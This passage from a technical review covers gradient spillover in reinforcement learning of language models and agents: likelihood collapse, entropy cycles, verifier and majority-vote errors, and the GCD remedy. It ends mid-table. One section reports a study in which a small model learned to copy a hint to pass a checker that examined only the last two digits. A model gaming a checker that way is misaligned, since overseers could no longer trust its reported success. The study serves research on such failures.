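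In the affected questions, the incorrect responses were often nearly right. For example, one question was how many primes below 30 are odd. An incorrect response lists the primes correctly and explains that it needs the intersection of two sets, but then leaves out 29 and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct steps as heavily as the omission. The tokens that score highest for lowering the probability of correct responses include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", all of which a correct response also needs. Other incorrect responses had the right answer in the wrong format.

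A correct step that appears in both successful and failed samples becomes less likely only if it appears more often in the failed samples, or if the version in the failed samples has a larger gradient.

### Accuracy without the penalties

Removing the penalties raised the likelihood of correct responses but did not produce a better model. After full training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.14% on five mathematics tests with GRPO and 39.84% with positive-only updates, up from 19.10% before training. The 1.3-point gap is small. AIME 2024, one of the five tests, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there would raise the average by about half that much.

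The similar scores make sense because positive-only training in effect has no baseline, and a baseline does not change the average policy gradient. For any single question, the average positive-only update points in the same direction as GRPO's but is $1-p$ times as long, where $p$ is the success rate, so positive-only training gives less weight to easy questions. The two updates can still differ a lot for a particular group of sampled responses. The positive-only update strongly reinforces the correct responses in that group, and a model can become much more likely to repeat them without getting much better at the question.

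A small or negative change in the likelihood of sampled correct responses is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself. Ren likewise argues against dropping negative samples, because penalties discourage bad behaviour and help the model generalise. A later paper, *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025), nevertheless updates on correct responses alone and cites Deng and colleagues' finding as its reason.

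### The collapse of search agents

The consequences look more serious for agents that use a search engine. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* studies Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters as they learn to answer factual questions. With plain GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps, and their reward fell to zero.

The study divides a training run into three phases. At first, the reward rises while the likelihood of correct responses stays flat. In the second phase, from about step 60 to step 120 in the example run, the likelihood declines slowly while the reward still rises and the gradients stay stable. After step 120, the likelihood drops sharply, the gradients grow rapidly and the reward begins to fall. Response length and the share of valid searches hardly change before the collapse, so longer responses cannot explain the decline.

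The study checked individual questions by repeating the reset-and-update test at several points in training, using questions from the first 50 in the training set. Between steps 120 and 140, the likelihood of correct responses fell after one update for more than half of the questions.

The proposed cause is that failed attempts often begin well. An agent may search for the right thing and then misread the results. The study counts the first search in a failed attempt as correct if it retrieves the same documents as a successful attempt's search. By step 140, about 60% of failed attempts had a correct first search. The first search also became less likely faster than the action after it, and eventually the model began to write random tokens in the first search.

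But correct searches in failed attempts are not enough to produce that decline. The study trains with five attempts per question. If two succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.22 and each failure −0.82. If both successes and 60% of the failures begin with a correct search, the rewards on that search total 2.45 and the penalties about 1.47, so GRPO still reinforces it. Shared first steps slow learning, but something else must strengthen the penalties to cause a decline.

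The study's explanation is low likelihood. After step 80, the model gave incorrect responses consistently lower probabilities than correct ones, which made their gradients larger. Search results add to the problem because the model did not write them, and each extra round of them lowered the likelihood of what the model wrote next. The study describes a "death spiral" in which penalties lower the likelihood of all the responses, which makes the gradients larger and the next penalties therefore more damaging.

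The likelihood starts to fall well before the gradients explode, which is consistent with the spiral. The single-update test is harder to interpret, because larger gradients can also mean larger steps, and large steps lower the likelihood of earlier samples even without coupling. LLDS, the study's penalty on falling likelihood, prevented the collapse, but such a penalty restrains the policy in general and could stabilise training for other reasons.

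Any explanation of the collapse also has to account for why PPO is comparatively stable on the same task. PPO uses a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going at each point, so a good search can receive credit even if the attempt later fails. If the penalties on shared first steps cause the collapse, this credit would help prevent it.

### Cycles of entropy

Li, Im and Li report that agents can recover from instability and then become unstable again. They trained Qwen and Llama models in ALFWorld and WebShop, using GRPO and a related algorithm, GiGPO, and tracked the policy's entropy. The agents' entropy repeatedly surged and subsided, whereas in mathematics training it usually falls early and stays low.

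Entropy first falls as the agent learns the required format, then rises sharply. On this account, it rises because successful and failed trajectories have become so alike that penalties on the failures also lower the likelihood of valid and correct trajectories, which spreads probability over many other outputs. The agent's trajectories then become more varied and interfere with each other less, so entropy falls as training reinforces the correct ones again. This makes the trajectories more alike, which sets up the conditions for another sharp rise.

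Their Lemma 3.2 gives the condition for the decline. For trajectory $j$ in a group of $G$, let $c_j$ be the average inner product of its gradient with all the gradients in the group, including its own. The group's average log-probability falls when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j\,c_j < 0$$

that is, when the failures' gradients align more strongly with the group than the successes' do, after weighting by advantage. A corollary gives a stricter condition under which every trajectory in the group loses likelihood, successes included. All the gradients must have cosines above some $\delta$, and even the shortest failure gradient, multiplied by $\delta$, must be longer than the longest success gradient. This is the group version of the ratio above $1/\rho$.

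Similarity may matter less here than Li, Im and Li suggest. If the trajectories are fair samples from the current policy, inner products between different trajectories average to zero. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the expected value of the sum is

$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{G}\Big)\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(R,\ \lVert g\rVert^2\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward. On average, then, a group's likelihood falls when its failures have longer gradients than its successes, however similar the trajectories are. Failures can have longer gradients because they contain more tokens or less likely ones, and the search-agent study points to the second reason. Similarity can still matter in particular groups, between tasks, or when the samples come from an older policy.

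Falling likelihood and rising entropy can also be linked by how the likelihood is measured. Li, Im and Li average the log-probability over the valid trajectories that the agent currently samples. The same average over all its trajectories, valid or not, is by definition the negative of the entropy. Once nearly every trajectory is valid, the likelihood curve must roughly mirror the entropy curve, so their opposite movement is not evidence that one causes the other. The same applies to the likelihood curves in the search-agent study, but not to its single-update test, which follows fixed responses.

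The damage during eruptions is easier to establish. Li, Im and Li examined 1,024 trajectories at each of several checkpoints. During eruptions, agents repeated more of their own sentences, and in WebShop they more often selected product attributes that did not appear on the page. Both faults could outlast the eruption, because training also rewards attempts that succeed despite them. In one run, a small Llama model's reward in WebShop fell to zero after an eruption.

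### Where the lost probability goes

Studies disagree about which outputs gain probability when good ones lose it. Ren expects the gains to go to outputs that are already likely, through the squeezing effect. In a small experiment with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, he trained a model on random sequences, rewarding some and penalising an equal number of others. The model's predictions became more concentrated, whereas rewards alone made them flatter. During DPO, the most likely token at each position also gained probability while both the preferred and the rejected responses lost it.

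The search agents and Li, Im and Li's agents instead moved towards flatter distributions. Squeezing describes the effect of penalties on unlikely outputs in a single state. Penalties flatten the distribution when they fall on likely outputs, such as a correct first search, or when penalties in other states also lower the probability of those outputs.

Liu and colleagues argue instead that flawed actions survive mainly because rewarding similar good actions also makes the flawed ones more likely. Li, Im and Li, who also train Qwen2.5 models in ALFWorld, emphasise penalties on bad samples that make good ones less likely. When there are only two options, these effects are the same, since the flawed action gains exactly the probability that the good one loses. The accounts differ when there are many possible outputs. Raising the probability of a particular flawed action should make an agent more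 consistent in its mistakes, as Liu and colleagues found for some repeated actions. Lowering the probability of good trajectories in general should make it more erratic, as in the eruptions. The faults that outlast an eruption suggest that an agent could go through both, with penalties spreading probability onto bad outputs and rewards then reinforcing those that happen to succeed.

### Splitting an update into rewards and penalties

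One could try to settle the matter by adding up the terms of each update separately:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y') \approx \eta \sum_{A_i > 0} A_i\,K(y', y_i) \;+\; \eta \sum_{A_i < 0} A_i\,K(y', y_i)$$

No published study appears to have made this split for a training run. Li, Im and Li make it only in the proof of their corollary. Li, Pandey and Chen make a different split, separating the effect of a sample's own prompt from that of other prompts. Ren comes closest by sorting tokens into beneficial and harmful ones by the sign of advantage times kernel, but he considers only their effect on correct responses and approximates the kernel by its output-layer part. Sorting tokens the same way by their effect on flawed actions would show how much of the rise in those actions' probability comes from rewards elsewhere.

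Even with exact gradients, the result would depend on the baseline. In the earlier appliance example, a heating task pushes "microwave" up in the cooling state by 0.194 on average. The contributions to that total change with the baseline, but the total does not:

| Baseline | From rewarding "microwave" | From penalising "fridge" and "sink" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.194 | 0 | 0.194 |
| 0.4 (the average reward) | 0.117 | 0.078 | 0.194 |
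| 1 | 0 | 0.194 | 0.194 |

On average, therefore, the question of whether rewards or penalties do more of the harm has no definite answer. It does have one for the actual samples in a run with a fixed baseline, where noise does not average out. The net change in the probability of particular good and flawed actions is more informative, because it does not depend on how the update is divided between rewards and penalties. An experimenter could choose a set of states, label the good and flawed actions in each, and record which actions each update moves in the wrong direction.

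Tracing those movements back to particular samples is difficult. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tried to find the attempts that had taught a model a certain behaviour. Records of whole training steps could identify the steps responsible but not the attempts within them, because each step merges its attempts into one update. The behaviour normally occurred mid-sentence, and when the study placed it at the start of a reply instead, the gradients no longer aligned and sometimes pointed the opposite way. Results also varied enough between runs to reverse the conclusion. Separating the effects of individual samples would therefore require a separate gradient for each attempt, target actions in their natural context, and several runs.

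It would also have to follow effects beyond the first update, because a penalty that makes a correct search rarer also changes which searches the agent tries next, and so what later updates can reward. *RL-IF* (2026) offers a way to estimate these effects. It slightly reduces one sample's weight in one update, then calculates how the resulting parameter change affects later updates, including through the attempts the model generates. Adding up these estimates separately for rewarded and penalised samples would cover both the immediate spillover and its later consequences.

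## Errors shared across many prompts

One can ask whether spillover from a whole batch will strengthen or suppress an error, even without tracing the error to particular samples. Two kinds of wrong answer can gain probability. An accepted error is a wrong answer that the checking program rewards by mistake. An unrewarded error never earns a reward under its own prompt but resembles an answer that earns one under another prompt, like "microwave" in a cooling task. Accepted errors are easier to study because an experimenter can plant them and control how many prompts share them.

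### Sixty-four multiplication problems

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen deliberately had a checker accept some wrong answers from a model small enough that they could compute all of its probabilities exactly. The model is a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters. The 64 prompts ask for the product of two digits between 2 and 9, and the answer can be any of the 100 two-digit strings. For each prompt, the checker accepts the right product and one wrong string, which is not the right answer to any of the problems. The setups range from a different wrong string for each prompt to the same one for all 64. The checker makes 64 errors at both extremes, so its error rate cannot explain a difference between them.

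Supervised training first brought the model to an average accuracy of 44% and gave the wrong strings a small probability. On average over prompts, these strings held 0.128 of the probability that the model gave to rewarded answers. Reinforcement learning then ran for 400 steps, with ten random seeds per setting.

An idealised form of reinforcement learning would leave this share of wrong answers at 0.128. If training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor, so the ratio of wrong to right answers among them stays the same.

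In the experiment, the wrong share fell to 0.025 when each prompt had its own wrong string and rose to 0.160 when all prompts had the same one. Accuracy reached 97.4% in the first setting and 84.0% in the second.

To check that shared parameters cause this difference, Li, Pandey and Chen trained a separate copy of the starting transformer on each prompt. In these copies, each doubling of the number of prompts with the same string raised the wrong share by 0.002, which is within the margin of error, compared with 0.021 in the shared model. When all 64 prompts had the same string, the copies' wrong share fell by 0.090 and their accuracy reached 95.9%.

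Coupling can lower or raise the odds of the wrong string against the right answer. In the shared model, these odds typically ended lower than in the separate copies by a factor of about 2.7 when each prompt had its own wrong string, but higher by a factor of about eight when all prompts had the same one.

### The threshold

The covariance formula for a batch explains both directions. Suppose that a wrong string $h$ has a kernel $\kappa_{xx'}$ between prompts $x$ and $x'$, and ignore the kernels between different strings. Let every prompt have the same pass rate $V$, the probability that the model gives a rewarded answer. The log-probability of $h$ under prompt $x$ then changes at the rate

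$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \kappa_{xx'}\,\pi(h \mid x')\,\big[r(x',h) - V\big]$$

A prompt that accepts $h$ contributes in proportion to $1-V$, and a prompt that rejects it contributes in proportion to $-V$. If the kernels are positive, the total is positive when

$$\frac{\sum_{x' \text{ accepts } h} \kappa_{xx'}\,\pi(h \mid x')}{\sum_{x'} \kappa_{xx'}\,\pi(h \mid x')} > V$$

The left side is the share of the string's kernel-weighted probability that comes from prompts where the string passes. The string gains probability as long as this share exceeds the pass rate.

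For example, suppose 16 of the 64 prompts accept a string, and the kernels and probabilities are the same across all prompts. At a pass rate of 20%, the accepting prompts contribute 16 × 0.8 = 12.8 and the rejecting ones −48 × 0.2 = −9.6, so the string becomes more likely. At a pass rate of 50%, the contributions are 8 and −24, so it becomes less likely. As the model improves, the average reward rises, so each success exceeds it by less and each failure falls further below it. The same error can therefore become more likely early in training and less likely later. If all 64 prompts accept the string, the pass rate can never exceed the share of accepting prompts, so the string never becomes less likely.

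The probabilities in the formula matter because training can penalise a string only where the model produces it. In the main experiment, a string that only one prompt accepts started with a probability of 3.3% under that prompt and 0.5% under the others, so training on the other prompts penalised it only weakly. In a second experiment, the starting model gave the same string nearly equal probability under every prompt, and only the set of accepting prompts varied. The shared model suppressed the string more than separate parameters did in all six settings, ranging from one accepting prompt to 32. The suppression disappeared only when all 64 prompts accepted the string.

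The threshold helps predict the direction of spillover but predicts its size poorly. Li, Pandey and Chen computed exactly how other prompts change the odds of the wrong string against the right answer. Predictions from kernels between identical strings had the right sign at 93% of 28 averaged points, but at only 70% of individual prompts. The part of the effect they omitted was typically about as large as the whole effect. The simpler version, which assumes equal kernels and probabilities, did little better than chance on individual prompts.

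### Variation with seed and step size

The average share rose from 0.128 to 0.160, but the runs varied widely. Nine of the ten final shares were between 0.02 and 0.22, and the tenth was 0.56. The median final share was 0.11, below the starting value, so the results in this setting do not establish that training amplifies an error that all prompts accept.

Other settings do show amplification. For each one, the table gives the change in the wrong share, averaged over ten seeds:

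| Training method | Learning rate | Separate string for each prompt | Same string for all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |

The common string ends with a higher probability in every row, but whether either kind of error grows depends on the step size. For the main results, Li, Pandey and Chen used a learning rate of 0.001, the smallest whose reward was within 0.001 of the best. At three times that rate, the reward was nearly the same, but the common string took over most of the rewarded probability. Models with separate parameters for each prompt also shift towards more errors at larger Adam steps, so spillover between prompts does not explain that part of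 the pattern.

The model is tiny and was given its errors on purpose, through supervised training. Its shared error is also the same two digits under every prompt. In a language model, the shared error is more likely to be a faulty method, such as a bad shortcut, that produces a different answer for each prompt.

### Fixing the checker

A developer who can repair only some of a checker's errors would do best to start with those that many prompts share. In another experiment, the checker accepted two wrong strings per prompt, one common to all prompts and one specific to each. Li, Pandey and Chen compared a repair that removes the common string with one that removes all the specific strings. Each repair removes 64 errors, so the two are equal by error count.

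At the lower learning rate, accuracy reached 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second. At three times that rate, the gap averaged 38 percentage points, with a standard error of 9, and the first repair was better in nine of ten seeds. The average reward stayed at 0.973 or above in every case, so someone watching only the reward would not have noticed the gap in accuracy.

Spillover seems to explain most of the larger gap but perhaps none of the smaller one. Models with separate parameters for each prompt also showed a gap, of 6 points, because the two kinds of error started with different probabilities. If the two effects add, spillover accounts for 32 of the 38 points at the higher rate and 2 of the 8 at the lower rate, and those 2 points are within the margin of error.

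### Errors that never earn a reward

The formula for the threshold also applies under a prompt that rejects the string. Only the term for the prompt itself changes, and it is proportional to $-V$ instead of $1-V$. Li, Pandey and Chen derive this result but do not measure it.

Their figures suggest how strong the effect could be. For the string that all prompts accept, the gradients under two different prompts had an average cosine of 0.29. If the gradients have equal lengths, the 63 other prompts together have about 18 times the weight of the prompt itself. Now suppose that one prompt rejects the string and the other 63 still accept it, with equal probabilities everywhere. At a pass rate of $V$, the push under the rejecting prompt is proportional to

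$$18\,(1-V) - V$$

This is positive until the pass rate reaches about 95%. For most of training, the wrong answer would become more likely, even though it never earns a reward under this prompt.

Spillover stops strengthening an error sooner when the answer is wrong for more of the training prompts. ALFWorld's training set has 459 heating tasks and 533 cooling tasks. If the agent named the microwave equally often in both, and coupling were equally strong between all of these tasks, the heating tasks would have 46% of the weight. Spillover would then strengthen "microwave" in cooling tasks only while the agent succeeded less than 46% of the time, and weaken it after that. Without cooling tasks in training, the heating tasks' share would be close to 100%, since the agent has little reason to name the microwave elsewhere, and spillover would keep strengthening "microwave" in cooling tasks until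 the agent always succeeded at heating. Most of the lasting errors from spillover should therefore occur on types of task that are left out of training.

### Spillover from correct answers

An accepted error can grow because training rewards it or because training rewards correct answers that resemble it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, separate these two causes. They write $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of giving a correct answer, an accepted wrong answer and a rejected answer. If a share $q$ of accepted answers is wrong, accepted errors gain on correct answers when

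$$(s_H - s_G)^\top (s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The term with $q$, called hack bias, comes from rewarding the errors themselves and is never negative. The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is spillover from rewarding correct answers and can be positive or negative. As $q$ approaches zero, only leakage remains, so an error that earns almost no reward can still gain on correct answers, just as an unrewarded error can.

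Moya and colleagues tested this in a simulated choice problem with eight prompts and 48 responses to each. Leakage started at −1, so spillover from correct answers opposed the errors, while hack bias started at $4q$. The checker accepted two thirds of the model's responses at the start:

| Wrong share of accepted responses at the start | Hack bias plus leakage | Correctness as the reward rose |
|---|---|---|
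| 10% | −0.6 | rose |
| 30% | +0.2 | rose, then fell |
| 50% | +1.0 | fell |

They then kept the wrong share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses, which altered the leakage. Correctness rose throughout when the leakage was −3, but at +1 it rose briefly and then fell. Spillover from correct answers can therefore determine whether an accepted error spreads, even if the checker's mistakes and the starting probabilities stay the same.

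Moya and colleagues also trained a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier digits wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying produces a different string each time, so it is the kind of shared error that the multiplication model cannot represent. But copying earned a reward on every prompt, so the collapse alone does not show how much spillover contributed.

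Unrewarded errors are easier to notice than accepted errors because they lower the measured success rate, provided the agent practises the tasks in which they occur. Moya and colleagues prove that accepted errors cannot be detected from a record of prompts, responses and rewards, because the record would look the same if those answers were correct.

### Majority-vote rewards

Training with majority voting routinely rewards wrong answers. The model answers a question several times, and training rewards the most common answer without checking it against a known correct answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) investigates why majority voting often works nearly as well as training with true labels.

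Researchers stored a compressed gradient for every response, which let them calculate the update that any reward would produce from the same responses. For five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared the updates from rewards based on majority votes and on true labels for mathematics questions. After correcting for the noise from sampling questions, they found that the cosine similarity between the two updates was 1 within the margin of error.

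The wrong labels had little effect on the direction because their errors had almost nothing in common from one question to the next. In Qwen3-4B-Base, on questions with a correct majority, the gradients from true labels had an average cosine of 0.022 between questions. The errors that majority voting added had a cosine of at most 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards.

A cosine of 0.022 seems negligible, but it matters once many gradients add up. Suppose all gradients have the same length, true gradients have a cosine of 0.02, and 30% of questions have a wrong label. The table gives the length of the summed errors relative to the true update:

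| Questions in the batch | Errors with a cosine of 0 | Errors with a cosine of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 36% |
| 2,000 | 9% | 31% |

Errors without a shared direction grow with the square root of the batch size, while the true update eventually grows in proportion to the batch size. When errors share a direction, they grow as fast as the true update, so in this example no batch size brings them below 30% of it.

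Wilson and colleagues tested the difference by corrupting true labels in two ways. When they reversed 20% of the labels at random, the corrected cosine with the true update stayed at 1 within the margin of error. When they reversed the same share by a common rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the cosine fell to 0.29. When the rule reversed about 30% of the labels, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true one. The multiplication experiment similarly held the number of errors constant and changed only how much they had in common.

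Training on other questions can counteract the effect of a wrong label. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions that had both right and wrong answers. The combined update still raised the expected rate of correct answers on 82% of those 76, according to a first-order calculation. In the multiplication model, spillover also suppressed accepted errors that were specific to one prompt.

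Wilson and colleagues estimate that, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient causes less than 1% of the change in its output. This figure understates the gradient's influence because their measure grows with the square of the change. A step ten times smaller reduced the measure about a hundredfold. In log-probabilities, the gradient's share is the square root of their figures, or roughly 3% to 9%, which is still small enough for the rest of the batch to outweigh a wrong label.

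The benefit also appeared on questions outside the training set. Before training, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66, or 20%. Drawing new samples from the same model corrected only about 7% of wrong majority answers.

True labels nevertheless produced a better model. On a test set of 500 problems, the most common of 64 answers was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after majority-vote training and 84.5% after training with true labels. Doubling the batch did not close the gap in a comparison after ten steps, so noise within each batch is probably not the reason. The errors at different training steps are slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true updates. They could therefore build up over runs longer than these, which lasted only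 26 steps.

### Interference between problems

Longer training can reduce the number of problems a model can solve, even if every reward is correct. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained three models with GRPO for 500 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they sampled four solutions to each problem from the starting model. They measured how each update changed the log-probabilities of the correct solutions. Each update used only 64 problems, so nearly all the change came from spillover.

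The updates increasingly lowered the likelihood of these correct solutions, which Nguyen and colleagues call negative interference. But this does not show that the model became worse at the problems. Let $P_0$ and $P$ be the probabilities of solving a given problem before and after training. The average change in log-probability of the starting model's correct solutions is

$$\log\frac{P}{P_0} - D$$

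where $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the mix of correct solutions has moved from the original one. Suppose a problem has four equally likely correct solutions, and training doubles the success rate but concentrates 97% of the successes on one solution. The first term is +0.69 and $D$ is 2.08, so the average log-probability falls by about 1.4 although the model solves the problem twice as often.

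Allowing the model many attempts gives more direct evidence of harm. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, Nguyen and colleagues found:

| Model | Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | none | 16.8% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 24.0% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | none | 11.6% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 29.4% | 60.7% |
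| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | none | 8.3% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | 15.8% | 50.7% |

The Qwen models became much more reliable on average but lost the ability to solve some problems they had occasionally solved before. Averaged over four test sets, the smaller Qwen model's success rate in 256 attempts fell below its starting value only after about 300 steps. Wilson and colleagues may have seen other problems improve because their runs were far shorter and they looked mainly at the most common answer.

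Spillover is a likely cause of these losses, but the evidence is a correlation. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the likelihood of correct solutions went with larger drops in the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. Both tend to fall as training proceeds, so a third factor, such as a general loss of variety, could cause both declines. Nguyen and colleagues' method, SELF, trains only on problems that the model's most likely response gets wrong, and it adds a penalty for forgetting the starting model's outputs. It raised the share of Minerva problems that the 7B model solved within 256 attempts to 71.7%. Because SELF changes two things, this result does not show how much of the improvement came from less interference.

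The Qwen models at first solved some problems by writing Python code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, and the models switched to it almost entirely during GRPO. On the Minerva test problems, however, code had been more accurate. Neither way of reasoning is wrong in itself, but a preference that helped on most of the training problems may have spread to test problems where it made the models less likely to succeed.

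## Training the model to represent good and bad actions differently

Spillover does the most harm when the model represents two situations similarly but they call for different actions. One remedy is to train the model to represent them differently. If training moves their hidden states apart so that the inner product falls, the output-layer part of the kernel shrinks in proportion.

In the appliance example, halving the inner product of the heating and cooling states from 0.9 to 0.45 would halve the unwanted rise of "microwave" in the cooling state, from about 0.02 to 0.01. In the long run, the probability of a flawed action can fall by more than half. In the model with a constant push, a coupling of 0.8 held the flawed action at a probability of 0.2. Halving the coupling halves the push, and the probability settles at about 0.09.

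Coupling between two good actions, or between two bad ones, is useful, so training must separate only good actions from bad ones. Liu and colleagues therefore train the model to tell the two kinds apart, which they expect will make the hidden states of good actions less similar to those of bad ones.

A model can learn to classify actions as good or bad without moving their hidden states apart. For example, two hidden states of length 1 with an inner product of 0.9 differ by a vector of length 0.45. A classifier can project each state onto the direction of that vector, multiply the result by 20, and assign each state to the correct class with 99% confidence while their inner product stays at 0.9.

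Another problem is that the kernel depends on the model's hidden state before it chooses a word. In the heating task, the good choice "microwave" and the bad choice "fridge" come from the same hidden state, so they can't be separated there. Instead, the heating state and the cooling state need to be further apart. Labelling finished actions as good or bad can achieve this only indirectly, for instance by making the model attend more closely to the word "hot" or "cool" in the task.

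### Generative classification disentanglement

Liu and colleagues call their method generative classification disentanglement (GCD), where "generative" means that the model writes its judgement out as text. The method adds a judging task to GRPO training:

1. Select a step from the agent's attempts, consisting of the situation and the agent's response.
2. Label the action good or bad.
3. Show the model the task and the step, and have it write several judgements. Each contains some reasoning, a verdict of 1 or 0, and a sentence of general advice. If the verdict is 0, the model also names a better action.
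4. Give each judgement a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and compute GRPO advantages within the group.
5. Add the resulting loss to the loss from acting:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GCD}}$$

Most of the labels come from simple rules. An action counts as bad if the agent later sees the same observation again, since the steps in between apparently achieved nothing. The last step of a successful attempt counts as good. These rules produce far more bad labels than good ones, so the model could earn a high reward by calling everything bad. If it did, every advantage would be zero and learning would stop. Liu and colleagues therefore also ask DeepSeek-V3 to judge actions, and they keep the labels it gives consistently. They tell it that the agent succeeds about 80% of the time, so it should consider an action's merits as well as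 its faults.

The labels contain errors. For example, an agent that leaves a countertop, searches three empty drawers and comes back has returned to an earlier observation, but its search may have been sensible.

GCD also depends on the coupling between judging and acting. The model learns to classify actions after reading them under a judging prompt, and this training must also improve its behavior under the acting prompt through shared parameters.

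A simpler design would attach a value head, a small extra output that predicts the label as a number. Liu and colleagues compared the two designs in supervised training, before any reinforcement learning, and tested the models on ALFWorld L1:

| Model | Demonstrations only | With written judgements | With a value head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.7% | 63.4% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2% | 66.7% | 63.7% |

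The paper's explanation is that predicting a number requires representations that conflict with those needed for acting, whereas writing a judgement is more like acting. The ranking is the same for both models, but the differences from plain training are only about two points in either direction.

### Suggestions in the training prompt

Liu and colleagues also use the model's critiques to change the agent's prompt. They collect the advice from the critiques, group it by theme, and have a language model condense each theme into one general rule. During training, the prompt includes these rules and an instruction to follow them. They leave the rules out at test time.

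The suggestions are meant to move common flaws out of the danger zone, where the penalty weakens as the flaw becomes more frequent. In the earlier example with balance points at 0.2 and 0.8, a flawed action that starts with a probability of 0.85 comes to dominate. If a suggestion lowers that probability to 0.70, ordinary training can bring it down to 0.2. Because the suggestion changes the starting probability, it could help even if the hidden states stayed as similar as before.

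### Success rates with GCD

In the text titled *Gradient Coupling*, Liu and colleagues trained agents without any supervised practice beforehand. Their success rates in ALFWorld were:

| Model and test level | GRPO | GCD | GCD with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, L0 | 92.9% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, L2 | 48.1% | 57.2% | 61.5% |
| 3B model, L2 | 39.7% | 44.7% | 45.2% |

The 7B model did not improve on tasks it had practised, but it gained 9.1 points on unseen types of task, and the suggestions added another 4.3 points. For the smaller model, the suggestions added only half a point.

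The text on reward miscalibration has a similar experiment with a 7B Qwen model and no supervised practice. In ScienceWorld, GCD raised the L2 score from 26.6% with GRPO alone to 31.2%. In ALFWorld, GRPO alone reached 48.4% on L2, almost the same as in the other text, but GCD raised the score only to 52.3%, less than half the gain in the other text. The difference between the two ALFWorld gains may be even larger, because one comparison in the miscalibration text uses the name GCD for judging combined with suggestions. The experiments may differ in other ways, but a gain that varies this much between two versions of one preprint is hard to estimate.

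Most of the results in the miscalibration text are for agents that had a cold start. These are the L2 scores, including those for GiGPO, which also gives credit to individual steps, and RLVMR:

| Model | Algorithm | ALFWorld, without GCD | ALFWorld, with GCD | ScienceWorld, without GCD | ScienceWorld, with GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 69.7% | 81.5% | 37.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GiGPO | 79.8% | 83.9% | 41.4% | 47.6% |
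| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RLVMR | 72.6% | 78.1% | 40.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 85.1% | 89.8% | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GiGPO | 91.4% | 92.4% | 47.6% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVMR | 86.7% | 92.3% | 42.9% | 48.4% |

GCD improved all these scores, by an average of 5.3 points. The average gain was 3.1 points on L1 and 2.2 on L0.

Liu and colleagues read this pattern as support for their explanation. Only spillover can discourage bad actions on L2 tasks. If GCD groups bad actions together and separates them from good ones, penalizing familiar mistakes should also discourage unfamiliar ones, and rewarding good actions should strengthen those unfamiliar mistakes less.

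However, agents also have more room to improve on L2, and the gains differ little between levels when measured as a share of the remaining failures. Averaged over the six pairs of runs in each environment, GCD removed 22% of L0 failures and 27% of L2 failures in ALFWorld, and 7% and 9% in ScienceWorld. The 7B agent without a cold start fits the paper's explanation better, since GCD removed 18% of its L2 failures and none of its L0 failures.

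### Noise and training time

Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the variation between runs has to be estimated from other work. In *EnvRL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same two Qwen models in ALFWorld with plain GRPO, using three random seeds each. The success rates had a standard deviation of 3.6 points for the 1.5B model and 5.2 for the 7B model. If Liu and colleagues' runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 5 points for the 1.5B model and 7 for the 7B model. The 1.5B model's 11.8-point gain would then be larger than chance variation would usually produce, but the 7B model's 4.7-point gain would not. Runs that begin with a cold start may vary less.

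Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole set of results. In all twelve pairs of cold-start runs, GCD had the higher average across the three test levels. GCD probably helps, though by an uncertain amount.

Judging also takes time. Liu and colleagues compared 200 epochs of ordinary training with 150 epochs of GCD. The scores match those of the 1.5B model on ALFWorld L2:

| Algorithm | Hours without GCD | Hours with GCD | Without GCD, epoch 200 | With GCD, epoch 150 | With GCD, epoch 200 |
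|---|---|---|---|---|---|
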